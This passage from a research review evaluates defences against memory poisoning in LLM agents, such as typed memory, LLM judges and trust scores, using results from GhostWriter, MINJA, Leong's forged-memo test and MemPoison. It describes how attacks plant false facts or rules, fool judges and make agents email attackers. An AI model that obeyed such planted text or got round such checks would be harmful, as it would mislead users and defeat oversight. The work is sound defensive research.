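If a rewriting model has the same effect as the change in wording, it should weaken planted commands that conflict with the user's limits. It would do little against a planted fact, because the agent only has to rely on the fact while doing the user's task. When the user asks for a message to the colleague in (c), the agent breaks no rule by using the address in its memory. The rewritten note might even be more convincing than the email, because it is in the assistant's own style and lacks the odd phrasing and unfamiliar sender that could have raised suspicion.

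If the finding about optional suggestions means that agents give less weight to polite statements, they may also give less weight to a user's own limit after a model has restated it politely. Torres and colleagues didn't test this, but a developer could avoid the risk by storing the user's limits as settings that code enforces.

How much removing commands helps also depends on how the agent presents its memories. ExpeL, which shows stored memories to the model as examples of past work rather than as facts, had the lowest activation rates for GhostWriter, at 28–63%. But when Torres and colleagues tried an ordinary AgentDojo prompt injection with an openly authoritative command, it worked on ExpeL 92% of the time and almost never on most of the other agents. Removing commands would therefore help ExpeL a great deal. It would help the agents that store facts less, because they mostly ignored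 such commands already and their main weakness was false information.

### Typed entries with limited authority

General rewording, such as summarising or paraphrasing, isn't a reliable way to remove a harmful payload. Zha and Wang (2026) studied this in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, where worms are texts that get one agent to save them and later pass them on to other agents. They put payloads through simulated summarising, paraphrasing and compression. Exact strings were fragile, but payloads optimised to survive rewording kept more of their intent to persist and spread than ordinary ones did. Zha and Wang report this as a trend, without rates.

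Their own defence limits the form of a memory instead of its wording. Summaries, tool outputs and notes written by a model go into a candidate store, which the agent doesn't load automatically. An entry moves to the trusted store only if it meets five conditions:

promote(c) = 1 if and only if Schema(c) ∧ SourceAllowed(c) ∧ ScopeAllowed(c) ∧ Auth(c) ≤ A_max ∧ TTL(c) ≤ T_max

- Schema: the entry fits one of the record types that the developer has defined.
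- SourceAllowed: the policy accepts entries from this source.
- ScopeAllowed: the entry applies only where the policy permits.
- Auth: the entry's authority is no higher than a set maximum.
- TTL: the entry's lifetime is no longer than a set maximum.

A language model can propose an entry but can't approve it. The schema check rejects free-form instructions about the future, tool permissions, executable commands and rules for contacting outsiders. When the agent loads its trusted memory, it receives a fixed rendering of each record, never the raw candidate text. The agent may write notes for a task in progress in a separate place for a limited period, after which the notes expire.

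The user's diet in (a) would fit a preference record. The request for French in (b) would fail as a free-form instruction, but it could pass as a reply-language setting if the developer had created one. The setting would need renewing when it expired. More specific requests, such as using French except with one client, may fit no type. Zha and Wang accept this loss of expressiveness in exchange for safety.

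The false address in (c) is a valid contact record, so the schema can't reject it. Whether it gets stored depends on whether the policy allows emails to update contacts. A session check leaves the developer with the same choice, and typed entries don't make it easier. They mainly ensure that stored entries can't contain orders.

Zha and Wang applied the defence to one of the three agent frameworks they had attacked. It blocked every attack they had demonstrated, and the agent could still update its memory, but they give no rates for this test. Typed entries were one of four mechanisms in the defence, along with restrictions on rereading suspect files, protected configuration files, and limits on what an agent may do after reading outside text. The memory check also looked for known injection patterns, so the test doesn't show how much the types contributed.

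The paper proves that no worm can persist under the defence, but the proof has limited relevance to false facts. It relies on labels that mark text from untrusted sources as tainted, and promoting text to the trusted store is one permitted way to clear the label. If the policy allowed promotion of a false address from an email, the system would treat the address as clean.

A sensible approach is to keep the original text in a log that the judge and the user can consult but the agent never loads. If the original were discarded, nobody could later check whether the rewritten sentence was faithful. MemIR, the typed memory of Jin and colleagues, gives the answering model each claim together with its evidence, which is good for accuracy but would put an attacker's wording back into the prompt.

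### Filters that edit text

PromptArmor and DataFilter also change untrusted text instead of simply blocking it, but they delete only suspected injections, whereas declarative rewriting replaces the whole passage. Deletion is better for accuracy because the remaining text can't acquire a new meaning. But it can't help with a polite email that gives a false address, because the email contains no separate instruction to delete. Declarative rewriting doesn't depend on detection because it changes every entry, including those that look harmless, but this also means the model could distort any of them.

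Torres and colleagues ran both filters on GhostWriter's payloads and measured only how many each detected. They didn't store the edited text and test whether the agent still misbehaved. Dash and colleagues likewise measured detection when they ran PromptArmor on their memory attacks. These results show that the filters miss many payloads, but not how harmful a payload remains after an edit removes part of it.

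None of the studies by Zhan and colleagues, Torres and colleagues, Zha and Wang, or Jin and colleagues tests declarative rewriting on its own as a defence for memory. Two of their comparisons come close. Zhan and colleagues compared bare and attributed sentences, but wrote the sentences themselves and included no attacker. GhostWriter compared commands with polite statements, but the attackers wrote both versions.

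A direct test would give the same agent the same attacks and legitimate requests under five conditions: original wording, bare statements, attributed statements, typed records, and original wording with a judge that can refuse it. It would measure how often the attacks changed the agent's behaviour and how often the agent still followed requests like (b). It should report false facts separately from commands, because an average over the two could make rewriting look effective when it had stopped only the commands.

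## Whether the judge can be misled by the text it inspects

A judge reads its instructions and the candidate memory in the same prompt, and nothing in the prompt's structure separates them. In a poisoning attempt, the attacker wrote the candidate memory, so it could include a line meant for the judge as well as a false claim meant for the assistant.

A misled judge can do less damage than a misled assistant. The judge usually has no tools and no access to the user's accounts, so an attacker who controls its answer only gets an entry stored, which would have happened without a judge. The damage is greater if the developer has dropped other safeguards because of the judge, or if later steps trust entries because the judge admitted them.

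Research on similar systems suggests that attackers can mislead judges. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and found significant vulnerabilities in systems that use language models as judges. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tailored attacks to each of 12 published defences against prompt injection and similar attacks, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

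### Four failures

A judge may follow an instruction contained in the candidate. For example, the email behind candidate (c), the colleague's new address, might also include an instruction for any automated reviewer to approve the note. If the judge accepts the note because of that line, that is ordinary prompt injection. The extraction model may happen to drop the line when it condenses the email, but an agent that stores text word for word would pass it on to the judge.

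A judge can also follow its own instructions and still reach the wrong answer because the text offers a plausible justification. For example, GhostWriter's polite email about a new colleague who handles records gives a normal reason to include an outsider in correspondence. The judge treats the email as evidence, and the evidence is false. This is an ordinary misjudgement that a careful human reader could also make.

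Nasr and colleagues attacked DataSentinel, an injection detector, with text that left the form of the answer unchanged but redefined some of the terms in the task, so the model carried out a different task from the one in its instructions. This attack is less clear-cut than some, but it is best classed as injection because it changed the criteria, which only the developer should set, whereas a false justification changes only the evidence.

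Sometimes the judge gives no usable answer and the system allows the write anyway. An attacker might cause this, for instance with a very long document, but it also happens by accident. The fault lies in the admission rule, since the judge hasn't misjudged anything.

The judge may share the weaknesses of the model it protects. If so, it is more likely to obey or believe a text that has already fooled the assistant or the extraction model, which is when the check is needed most.

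### A small judge that let every attack through

In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) tested a judge that failed open. The attack ran over four sessions. In the first, the user asked the agent to look up compliance rules in a document store and save them to memory. The store contained a forged memo that cited financial regulations and required the agent to forward all outgoing email to an outside audit address. After two unrelated sessions, the user asked the agent to review its stored policies and draft a project status email. The attack counted as successful if the agent emailed the attacker.

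The judge was a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. It read each retrieved document before the agent did and could withhold it. If the call to the judge timed out, returned an error or gave a reply the code couldn't parse, the system treated the document as harmless. This judge inspected documents rather than candidate memories, but catching the memo would have kept the false rule out of memory. Leong later tested larger judges on the same memo.

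| Judge | Times it read the memo | Times it flagged the memo | Attack success with the judge running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 360 | 0 | 88.9% (88.6% with no defence) |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 120 | 0 | 100% (100% with no defence) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 each | 50 each | Not tested |

The smallest judge made no difference. Leong ran it with nine open models as the agent, 40 times each. Agents emailed the attacker in 88.9% of runs with the judge and 88.6% without it, a difference of one run in which an undefended agent timed out before sending anything. With the judge in place, eight of the nine agents emailed the attacker in every run, while the ninth never did so with or without the judge.

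It isn't clear how much failing open contributed. The judge wrote a reason for passing the harmless documents but left the reason blank for the memo. Leong thinks the model was probably too weak to recognise the attack, and notes that the error handling doesn't by itself explain the blanks. The verdicts don't show which happened, because a failed call and a verdict of "harmless" both let the document through. A system that fails open should at least log failed calls separately from "harmless" verdicts.

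The three larger models caught the memo every time and wrongly flagged none of 50 harmless documents, drawn from ten compliance texts. Leong showed them one document at a time and didn't run them as part of an agent. All 50 readings of the memo used the same text, so they didn't test other attacks. The larger models also had a different prompt and answer format from the small ones, so size may not be the only reason they did better.

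The memo's instruction was for the agent and contained nothing aimed at a judge, so the small judges' failures look like misjudgement. Leong's results also complicate the idea of shared weaknesses. As agents, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each stored the attacker's address in all ten runs. GPT-5.1 sent email to it in all ten, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in five. Yet both models recognised the memo every time when asked to judge it, probably because the judge has only one question to answer, while the agent is busy carrying out a user's request to find and save compliance rules. Running the same model again with a narrower question can therefore help, at least against an attack that isn't aimed at the judge.

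### Countermeasures

A developer can mark the candidate memory as data by placing it between delimiters in the prompt and telling the judge to assess everything inside them and obey none of it. Code should first remove any copies of the delimiters from the candidate, so that the text can't appear to end early. This is meant to create the boundary between instructions and data that the prompt otherwise lacks. It addresses the risk that the judge obeys the candidate, but not the risk that the judge misjudges it, since a false justification is just as convincing between delimiters.

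Tests of similar markings on agents are discouraging. Nasr and colleagues tested Spotlighting, which uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest. Fixed attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time, but attacks designed around the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. In one of Leong's experiments, GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1-mini each followed a rule recalled from memory in all 50 runs, even though a prefix marked it as unvalidated. When the system prompt explicitly banned following such rules, GPT-5.1 always obeyed the ban and GPT-4.1-mini never did. Marking adds almost no overhead, so it's worth doing, but developers should test it on the model they plan to use.

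Restricting the judge to fixed output fields limits what a manipulated judge can pass on. Gao and colleagues' judge has to answer in a fixed JSON format, and code can discard anything outside it. The format includes a brief free-text reason, which the system should log for the developer and keep out of other models' prompts. Restricting the output matters most for a judge that also rewrites memories, because an attacker who controls it could write text directly into memory for the assistant to read later. But a judge can still give a wrong score in the correct format, as the DataSentinel attack suggests.

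The system should supply the source label, as in a session check, and put it in the prompt outside the delimiters. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), which studies forged notes about completed safety steps, assumes an attacker who knows the memory's field names and source-label values, since any developer who uses the same framework can look them up. A judge that infers the source from the candidate may therefore be reading a forged label identical to a real one. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues more broadly that the defences which survive adaptive attackers tend to rely on things an attacker can't easily change, such as a text's origin.

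When code makes the final decision, the judge's answer is only one input to the admission rule. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from models under nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The defence that held checked the model's responses in ordinary code and let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. That task was fairly easy, presumably because the code had a list of secrets to look for, but no such list exists for false addresses.

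Code protects less against a misled judge when the judge supplies all its inputs. In S3, the strictest of AM-Sentry's policies, the judge produces all seven scores, so a manipulated score goes directly into the code's calculation. A rule that no email may change a stored address until the user confirms the change avoids this problem because it applies whatever the judge answers, but it also delays genuine changes until then.

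Another option is to use a different model for the judge, since text that fools the extraction model may not fool another one. *Beyond Pattern Matching* lists disagreement between models among the signals that are hard for an attacker to manipulate. But a different model isn't necessarily more robust. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) evaluated ten judge models and found that no family was uniformly robust, and that the wording of the judge's prompt made a large difference. Nasr and colleagues add that stacking several detectors didn't solve the problem. Leong's results with small judges suggest that developers should first choose a model strong enough to recognise an attack, then consider whether it should differ from the assistant's model.

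If the system fails closed, it refuses a memory write whenever it can't read the judge's reply, so an attacker gains no approval by breaking that reply. The attacker can still block the user's own memories if the judge reviews all the candidates from a session in one call, because a single hostile document that breaks the reply would block the whole batch. Giving each candidate its own call avoids this but requires more calls. Reviewing the whole batch first, and checking candidates one at a time only when the batch fails, would usually require fewer.

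The developer also controls how much untrusted text the judge reads. A session check needs the transcript, including any hostile email in it, so it exposes the judge to more of the attacker's words than a check on a single short note does. The extra evidence is usually worth the risk, because the judge can't tell from the note in (c) alone that only an email supports it. As a compromise, the developer can give the judge the user's turns in full and only the cited passages from emails and tools.

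### The judge that reads only scores

S3 uses a second judge to check for signs that the candidate memory manipulated the first. Torres and colleagues give this second judge only the seven scores and the source metadata, not the candidate text. If it flags a reasonable suspicion of manipulation, the system drops the memory.

Withholding the candidate is a good idea, because an attacker can't give instructions to a model that never reads the attacker's text. It works only if the code checks that each score is a number between 0 and 1, and if the metadata contain nothing the attacker wrote. The published procedure doesn't list what the metadata contain. A label such as "external, untrusted" is safe, but the sender's display name or the subject line would let the attacker's text reach the judge.

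ShadowMem, a defence that checks an agent's tool calls rather than its memory writes, isolates its judge in a similar but weaker way. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a component that keeps security notes on the agent's work and a judge that reads those notes instead of the full history. Wang, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's behaviour can still influence the notes. An attacker can do much less with seven numbers than with notes in ordinary language, but the judge also learns much less from them.

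The next table shows what the second judge could notice if the first made various mistakes.

| Mistake by the first judge | What the second judge sees | Could it notice? | Rule that would do the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores an untrusted email as if the user had written it | Source trust of 1.0 beside an untrusted sender | Yes | Set the source score from the metadata |
| Recognises an outsider's command but scores it as harmless | A directive from an untrusted sender, with no potential for harm | Probably | Refuse directives from untrusted senders |
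| Scores an outsider's false address as harmless | Scores that would also fit a harmless note from the same sender | No | None based on the scores |
| Accepts a false address from a colleague's hijacked account | Consistent, favourable scores | No | None based on the scores |

The second judge can detect a contradiction between the scores and the source, or among the scores, but it can't detect whether a score is right for the text. This is a serious limitation for candidate (c) when the first judge misses the danger. The second judge would then see a low trust score and an untrusted sender, which are consistent with each other. A harmless note from an outside supplier about its opening hours could produce the same scores and metadata.

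For contradictions that the second judge can notice, a plain rule is usually better. Code that sets the source score from the metadata corrects the mistake and lets the candidate memory continue, while the judge can only refuse it. The rule also needs no model call and gives the same answer each time. A model might still help when the metadata need interpretation, for example when a sender has a colleague's name but writes from an outside domain. But a lookup in the company directory would settle most of those cases, and showing the name to the judge would again expose it to text that the attacker chose.

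Torres and colleagues test S3 only as a whole, so the second judge's share of the refusals is unknown. Their attackers didn't know about the defence, so they probably seldom tried to manipulate the first judge, which would have left the second with little to find. A fair test would include attacks on the first judge and compare the second judge with the plain rules above.

### How far results from other judges apply

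Tests by Torres and colleagues and by Leong show that judges vetting memory writes can misjudge hostile text, and that weaker models do so far more often. Neither study tried to make the judge follow instructions in a candidate memory. The idea that an attacker could do this comes from work on injection detectors, agents, and judges that grade other models' answers. The inference is reasonable because a memory judge also reads untrusted text in the same prompt as its instructions.

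The success rates are much less likely to carry over to a memory judge. Nasr and colleagues attacked detectors with an automated search that used the detector's verdict and confidence score from each attempt to improve the next one. Someone who emails an assistant normally doesn't learn whether the judge refused the note. Most of the detectors were also small classifiers trained to recognise injections, while a memory judge can be a much stronger model with a broader question to answer. Even for the same defences, results depend on the test. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports adaptive attack success of up to 50.0% for a group that includes PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, while Nasr and colleagues measured 71% to 96% for these three.

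An attacker who can install the same assistant can practise on a private copy, with full access to its memory, before sending anything to the victim. The attacker may then need to get only one entry past the judge. Despite their results, Nasr and colleagues consider detectors useful as one part of a defence because they block some unsophisticated attacks, and the same is probably true of memory judges.

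## What judges caught and missed in query-only injection tests

In a query-only injection, everything the attacker writes arrives as an ordinary user query, so source labels and session checks don't help. The judge can rely only on the content, so these tests are a good measure of how well a language model can recognise a harmful memory by reading it.

### How the attack plants a record

Dong and colleagues published their MINJA attack in March 2025 and presented it later that year at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. It targets shared memory banks whose stored reasoning the agent reuses as worked examples.

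Suppose the attacker wants a medical agent to confuse patient A with patient B. The attacker asks a normal question about A and adds a false explanation of why the agent should look up B instead. The agent repeats the switch in its own reasoning and stores the result. The attacker then repeats the question, shortening the explanation each time, while the agent picks up the switch from the records it has just stored. The last version has no explanation, so the final record pairs a normal question about A with reasoning about B. When another user asks about A, the agent retrieves records like this one and copies their reasoning.

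Dong and colleagues attacked three agents. One writes database code to answer questions about hospital records, which came from two datasets, MIMIC-III and eICU. Another shops on a simulated website, and the third answers multiple-choice questions. For each combination of agent, model and data, they chose nine pairs of a victim term and a false target, such as two patients, two drugs or two products. They sent 15 attack queries per pair (10 for the multiple-choice agent), mixed with legitimate queries from other users, and then asked new questions that contained the victim term.

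| Agent | Model | Injection success rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, MIMIC-III | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Medical, eICU | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Shopping | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Question answering | GPT-4 | 100.0% | 68.9% |
| Question answering | GPT-4o | 100.0% | 68.9% |

The average success rates are 98.2% for injection and 76.8% for the attack. On questions without the victim term, the medical and shopping agents did about as well as before, so an operator monitoring overall accuracy would probably not notice the attack. The question-answering agent lost ten percentage points.

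User feedback provided little protection. The medical and question-answering agents stored every record, because their users can't easily tell whether an answer is right. The shopping agent stored only records the user found satisfactory, but the attacker is the user when the query is an attack.

### GPT-4o as the judge

Dong and colleagues then had GPT-4o inspect the queries using two prompts. The targeted prompt, written for the medical agent, asked whether the query suggested that one patient's data was stored under another patient. The general prompt asked GPT-4o to flag anything that might carry a risk. The table shows how many attack queries GPT-4o caught with each prompt, and how many of 50 legitimate queries it wrongly flagged with the general prompt.

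| Agent | Targeted prompt, attacks caught | General prompt, attacks caught | General prompt, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, MIMIC-III | 131 of 135 (97.0%) | 123 of 135 (91.1%) | 34 of 50 (68%) |
| Medical, eICU | 130 of 135 (96.3%) | 121 of 135 (89.6%) | 3 of 50 (6%) |
| Shopping | 0 of 135 (0%) | 53 of 135 (39.3%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |
| Question answering | 0 of 90 (0%) | 29 of 90 (32.2%) | 2 of 50 (4%) |

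The targeted prompt did very well on the medical agent, but its developers already knew the attack. The result shows that GPT-4o can recognise a trick once someone has described it. The prompt caught nothing on the other two agents because their attacks didn't involve patients' data. One used a false claim about which products were available, and the other used an invented rule for changing the answer. A developer could write a targeted prompt for each agent, but would have to guess how an attacker might justify the switch.

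The study doesn't report how many false positives the targeted prompt produced. The number may not be negligible, since hospitals do merge duplicate patient records and a clinician might mention a genuine merge in a query.

The general prompt doesn't require knowledge of the attack, but it missed most attack queries on the shopping and question-answering agents. About nine of the 15 attack queries for each pair of products got past it, and an attacker may not need that many. Sunil and colleagues reached a 62% success rate with two attack queries on a medical agent with an empty memory.

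On MIMIC-III the general prompt had the opposite problem. If 10 of every 1,000 queries were attacks, then at the measured rates the judge would catch about nine and also flag about 673 of the 990 legitimate queries, so nearly 99% of its alarms would be false. At the eICU rates, it would flag about 59 legitimate queries for every nine attacks it caught, which a hospital might accept if a false alarm's only consequence were a lost memory.

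Dong and colleagues don't explain why the two medical datasets differ so much. Patient numbers are at best part of the explanation. The published MIMIC-III examples all ask about a patient by number, which a judge looking for any risk might treat as a privacy problem, but many eICU questions contain patient numbers too. The samples are also small, and even zero false positives in 50 queries is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

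GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one might catch more of the shopping attacks. However, a query's text doesn't show whether a product is out of stock, so even a better model would need the shop's inventory to be sure.

### Queries and finished records

The judge in this test, GPT-4o, read user queries rather than finished memory records. The attack gradually removes the suspicious text from the query until only an unchanged question from the dataset remains, and no judge could reasonably flag that question. GPT-4o must therefore have caught earlier versions, although the study doesn't specify which version it read.

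Stopping the early versions of an attack query may be enough, because the later ones depend on the records the early ones leave behind. But if some get through, the attacker can continue with queries that look increasingly normal. So even the four attack queries that the targeted prompt missed on MIMIC-III could matter.

The harm from a false positive also depends on what the system does with a flagged query. If the system refuses the query, a clinician gets no answer about a patient. If it answers but doesn't store the record, the clinician loses nothing immediately. The second policy seems much better for a judge with a false positive rate of 68%, though the agent would then learn from only about a third of its legitimate work.

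A judge that reads the finished record has more evidence, because the record contains both the question and the reasoning. In the final MIMIC-III records, the question names one patient and the code looks up another. A simple program could compare the two patient numbers without a language model. The question-answering attack moved each answer four letters along the alphabet, so a question with options A to D received an answer from E to H. A program that rejects answers outside the listed options would refuse all of these records. Such checks are specific to an agent and wouldn't stop every possible false target, but they take almost no compute and have few false positives.

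Dong and colleagues didn't test comparisons like these. They considered filtering finished records by their embeddings, the lists of numbers the system uses to find similar text, but found that malicious and legitimate records overlapped too much to separate.

### A trust score with two opposite results

Sunil and colleagues built a more elaborate defence for a medical agent under the same attack. It combines keyword rules, a model's assessment and a trust score between 0 and 1.

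The keyword rules look for phrases typical of the attack, and a language model can classify queries the rules don't settle. The system skips any query that looks high-risk. After the agent answers, a guard model scores whether the generated code is safe and relevant to the question, and whether the answer matches the correct one in the dataset. Code then adjusts the score by checking the answer again, looking for dangerous operations and known poisoning phrases, and optionally running the generated code in an isolated environment. The system stores the record if the score is high enough. At retrieval, it lowers the scores of older records and ignores any that fall below a threshold.

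The researchers ran this defence once with GPT-4o-mini and once with Gemini 2.0 Flash, using a set of 101 poisoned queries.

| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate memories scored | 23 | 151 |
| Candidates stored | 0 | 82 |
| Poisoned candidates stored | 0 | 54 |
| Scores of stored candidates | none stored | 1.0 for all |
| Scores of rejected candidates | 0.0 to 0.4 | 0.28 to 0.40 |

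The GPT-4o-mini run stored no entries at all, poisoned or not, so it doesn't show whether the score separates good memories from bad ones. Only two of the 101 poisoned queries appear among the rejections at this stage. Sunil and colleagues think the guard model stopped many of the others earlier, but they don't report how many.

With Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54 of the 82 stored entries were poisoned and 28 were legitimate. All 54 poisoned entries had the highest possible score. The published figures don't separate the 69 rejected candidates into poisoned and legitimate. If each of the 101 poisoned queries produced one candidate, the remaining 50 candidates were legitimate, and the defence stored 53% of the poisoned candidates and 56% of the legitimate ones, which is hardly better than chance.

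Sunil and colleagues also found that no low-scoring entry had been stored and no high-scoring one rejected, which only confirms that the code applied its threshold. They acknowledge that the scores themselves were misplaced, and that the defence worked as a "confidence filter" rather than a "security filter". The retrieval check couldn't correct the mistake because it relied on the same scores. At a threshold of 0.5, it would have let all 82 entries through.

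The score used the dataset's correct answers, which a real hospital assistant wouldn't have. Surprisingly, poisoned records still received full marks. This may be because the agent sometimes ignored the false explanation and answered correctly, so its answer passed the check even though the stored question contained the attacker's text. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

Each run also used the same model as both agent and guard. If Gemini accepted the attacker's explanation while answering the query, it may well have accepted it again while assessing the answer. This design can't show whether GPT-4o-mini was a stricter guard or produced worse answers for the guard to assess. A better experiment would run each guard with each agent and report results for the keyword rules and the model's assessment separately. The keyword rules need particular attention because the 54 poisoned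 entries contained a label that the rules were written to catch.

For future work, Sunil and colleagues suggest checking any claimed redirection against a database that users can't change. This seems more promising than adjusting the threshold, because the hospital's records can show whether patient A's data has moved, however convincing the attacker's explanation is.

### Correct memories already in the store

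The same study found that correct records already in memory had a large effect on attack success, although they aren't a defence. Sunil and colleagues first attacked an agent with an empty memory, then one that already held six correct records, two of them about the victim. They used 50 wordings of the attack against a single pair of patients, and the agent retrieved three records per question. In further runs, they raised the number of attack queries from two to four, which made no significant difference by itself, and then raised the number of retrieved records. The table gives attack success rates.

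| Memory before the attack | Records retrieved | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 52.94% |
| Six correct records | 3 | 6.67% | 0% |
| Six correct records | 5 | 20% | 13.33% |
| Six correct records | 10 | 38% | 27.27% |

The correct records helped by taking up space in the prompt. This agent ranked records by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one question into another. Correct questions about the same patient were closer to the victim's question than attack queries with a long explanation attached, so they took most of the three places. When the agent retrieved ten records instead, GPT-4o-mini probably received the whole store of six correct and four attack records. Its attack success rate was still only 38%, which suggests that correct examples also help when they appear in the prompt beside the poisoned ones.

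Llama stored nearly all the poisoned text in every setting. When the memory already held the six correct records and the agent retrieved three, it never acted on that text, but the attack began to work when the agent retrieved more records. Leong found something similar with a different attack. Three newer models never emailed the attacker when asked only for a draft, but did so in 5, 6 and 20 of 20 runs when asked to send the message. A judge that keeps such entries out is therefore useful even if the current agent ignores them.

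False positives may also weaken security. A judge that rejects most legitimate records makes the agent less useful and leaves it without the correct examples that would compete with a poisoned one. The GPT-4o-mini run of the trust score left the memory empty, and the attack worked best when the memory was empty. If even a few poisoned records got past such a judge, the agent would have few or no correct records to retrieve alongside them. Nobody has tested this combination, but the risk is a reason to prefer a judge with fewer false positives.

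Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be very difficult in a real hospital system with millions of records. This probably goes too far. In their test, correct records about the same patient helped against the attack, but most of those millions would concern other people. A patient new to the hospital has no such records yet.

Dong and colleagues report results that support this caution. They varied the number of legitimate queries that didn't mention the victim, using three victim–target pairs for each dataset.

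| Agent | Attack success with 25 legitimate queries | With 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, MIMIC-III | 68.9% | 31.1% |
| Medical, eICU | 95.6% | 88.9% |
| Shopping | 98.9% | 97.8% |

Unrelated records halved the success rate on MIMIC-III but made little difference elsewhere. Dong and colleagues suggest that MIMIC-III questions are short and similar from patient to patient, so records about other patients can be retrieved instead of the poisoned ones. Where questions vary more, a poisoned record about the victim is still the closest match.

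Dilution had even less effect on a different memory attack. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) tested malicious memories that change which tools an agent uses. With one malicious record among 100 harmless ones, the attack still succeeded in 91.7% of cases with GPT-5 mini, 94.4% with Claude 4.5 and 100% with Gemini. Summarising entries before storage was a better defence, lowering both injection and attack success rates to 61–64% on all three models.

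### Later tests with newer models

Other researchers have since used MINJA to test their own work, and their results without a defence vary far more than the original ones. *MIND* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) ran MINJA on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the benchmark that the original question-answering agent used. It also tested an auditor, a language model that inspects each memory the agent is about to use and cleans it if it looks harmful.

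| Model | Injection success, no defence | With auditor | Wrong answers, no defence | With auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 91.79% | 2.96% | 29.05% | 8.24% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.04% | 0.56% | 35.74% | 24.63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.04% | 0.86% | 41.30% | 36.93% |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.09% | 0.31% | 17.65% | 20.38% |

The most capable model, DeepSeek-V4, was also the easiest to inject. This fits an earlier test by Dong and colleagues, whose attack on DeepSeek-R1 reached 100% injection and more than 90% attack success. The attack requires the model to follow and reproduce a multi-step argument, which small models may do badly. Low injection rates on weak models are therefore not a sign of good security, and upgrading the model could make an agent easier to poison.

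The auditor reduced injection to below 3% on every model, a much better result than the general prompt's 32.2% detection rate on similar questions would suggest. Working at retrieval probably helped. MINJA relies on the agent retrieving its own earlier records, so an auditor at that stage can interrupt the attack even when the query looks normal. The auditor also reads the stored records, not just the queries.

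But Liu and colleagues give no false positive rate, and an auditor that removed nearly every memory would also prevent injection. The wrong-answer rates, which include ordinary mistakes as well as the attacker's target answers, offer only indirect evidence. They fell on three models, by about 21 percentage points on DeepSeek-V4. On Qwen3 8B, where there was little poison to remove, they rose by 2.73 points, which could be chance or the result of losing useful examples. The auditor also roughly doubled the time per question for DeepSeek-V4, from 3.94 to 8.59 seconds.

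*From Attack Success to Attack Severity* (Zou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used MINJA as a baseline for a new attack. It counted an attack as successful when the agent completed a task with clean memory but failed it with poisoned memory. The success rate depended on the task as much as on the model. With GPT-4o, MINJA succeeded in 13.6% of cases on AgentDojo, the benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, and in 60.0% on τ³-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. With Llama 3.1 70B, the rates were 27.8% and 43.3%.

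Zou and colleagues also measured average harm as the failure rate with poisoned memory minus the failure rate with clean memory. For MINJA with GPT-4o on τ³-bench, the difference was about 18 percentage points. On AgentDojo it was −9.7 points, with a margin of error of 10.4, so the poisoned memory did no measurable harm on average, even though the attack counted as successful in 13.6% of cases.

AgentDojo's low figures may be due to its varied tasks, since MINJA works best when later queries closely resemble the planted ones. Customer service, hospital records and online shopping all involve many near-identical requests. An operator of such a system should expect rates closer to the original ones than to AgentDojo's, at least until someone has run the attack on that agent with its current model.

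## How judges compare with other filters in memory-poisoning benchmarks

A judge needs a model call for every candidate memory, so it should do better than filters that run as ordinary code or a small classifier. Query-only injection is a poor test of whether it does, because it is one kind of attack on one kind of memory. The MemPoison benchmark by Gao and colleagues covers a wider range and tests a write-time judge and eleven other defences on the same 1,227 cases.

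### What MemPoison measures

Each case has harmless background memories, one or more hostile entries, and a later task with two reference answers, one correct and one that the attacker wants. There are three levels of attack:

- **Direct** (353 cases): one entry that is harmful on its own, such as a false address.
- **Split** (253 cases): several entries that look plausible separately and mislead the agent only when it retrieves them together.
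- **Dormant** (621 cases): one entry that changes nothing until a later task meets its condition, such as a rule that applies only to month-end reports.

Reviewers read the last 2,575 candidate cases and threw out 1,007, mostly direct attacks that were too obvious or unrealistic. The remaining direct attacks are therefore probably harder to spot than a careless attacker's.

The main measure is the behavioural corruption rate, another name for the attack success rate. It is the share of all answers given with poisoned memory that match the attacker's target.

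Code compares the words of each answer with the correct answer and the attacker's target. It counts the answer as corrupted if it matches the target well enough and clearly better than it matches the correct answer. To check the code, two people labelled 800 answers. Where they agreed that an answer was correct or corrupted, the code gave the same label 98% of the time. But it also counted 63 answers as corrupted that both people had called ambiguous, so the published corruption rates may be slightly too high.

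The judge was Qwen3-8B, a small open model, regardless of which of the ten models ran the agent. Its prompt asked for a strict decision, and the judge screened for suspicious instructions, unsafe operational changes, hidden changes to where information is sent, and tampering with credentials or service addresses. The admission threshold was 0.20. Gao and colleagues set the adjustable thresholds using separate clean data, aiming for each filter to keep 85% of legitimate memories.

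### Results by type of attack

The table gives corruption rates in percent, averaged over the ten agent models and three memory designs. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. Input moderation and memory sanitisation are adapted from the defences by Sunil and colleagues.

| Defence | How it works | All | Direct | Split | Dormant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
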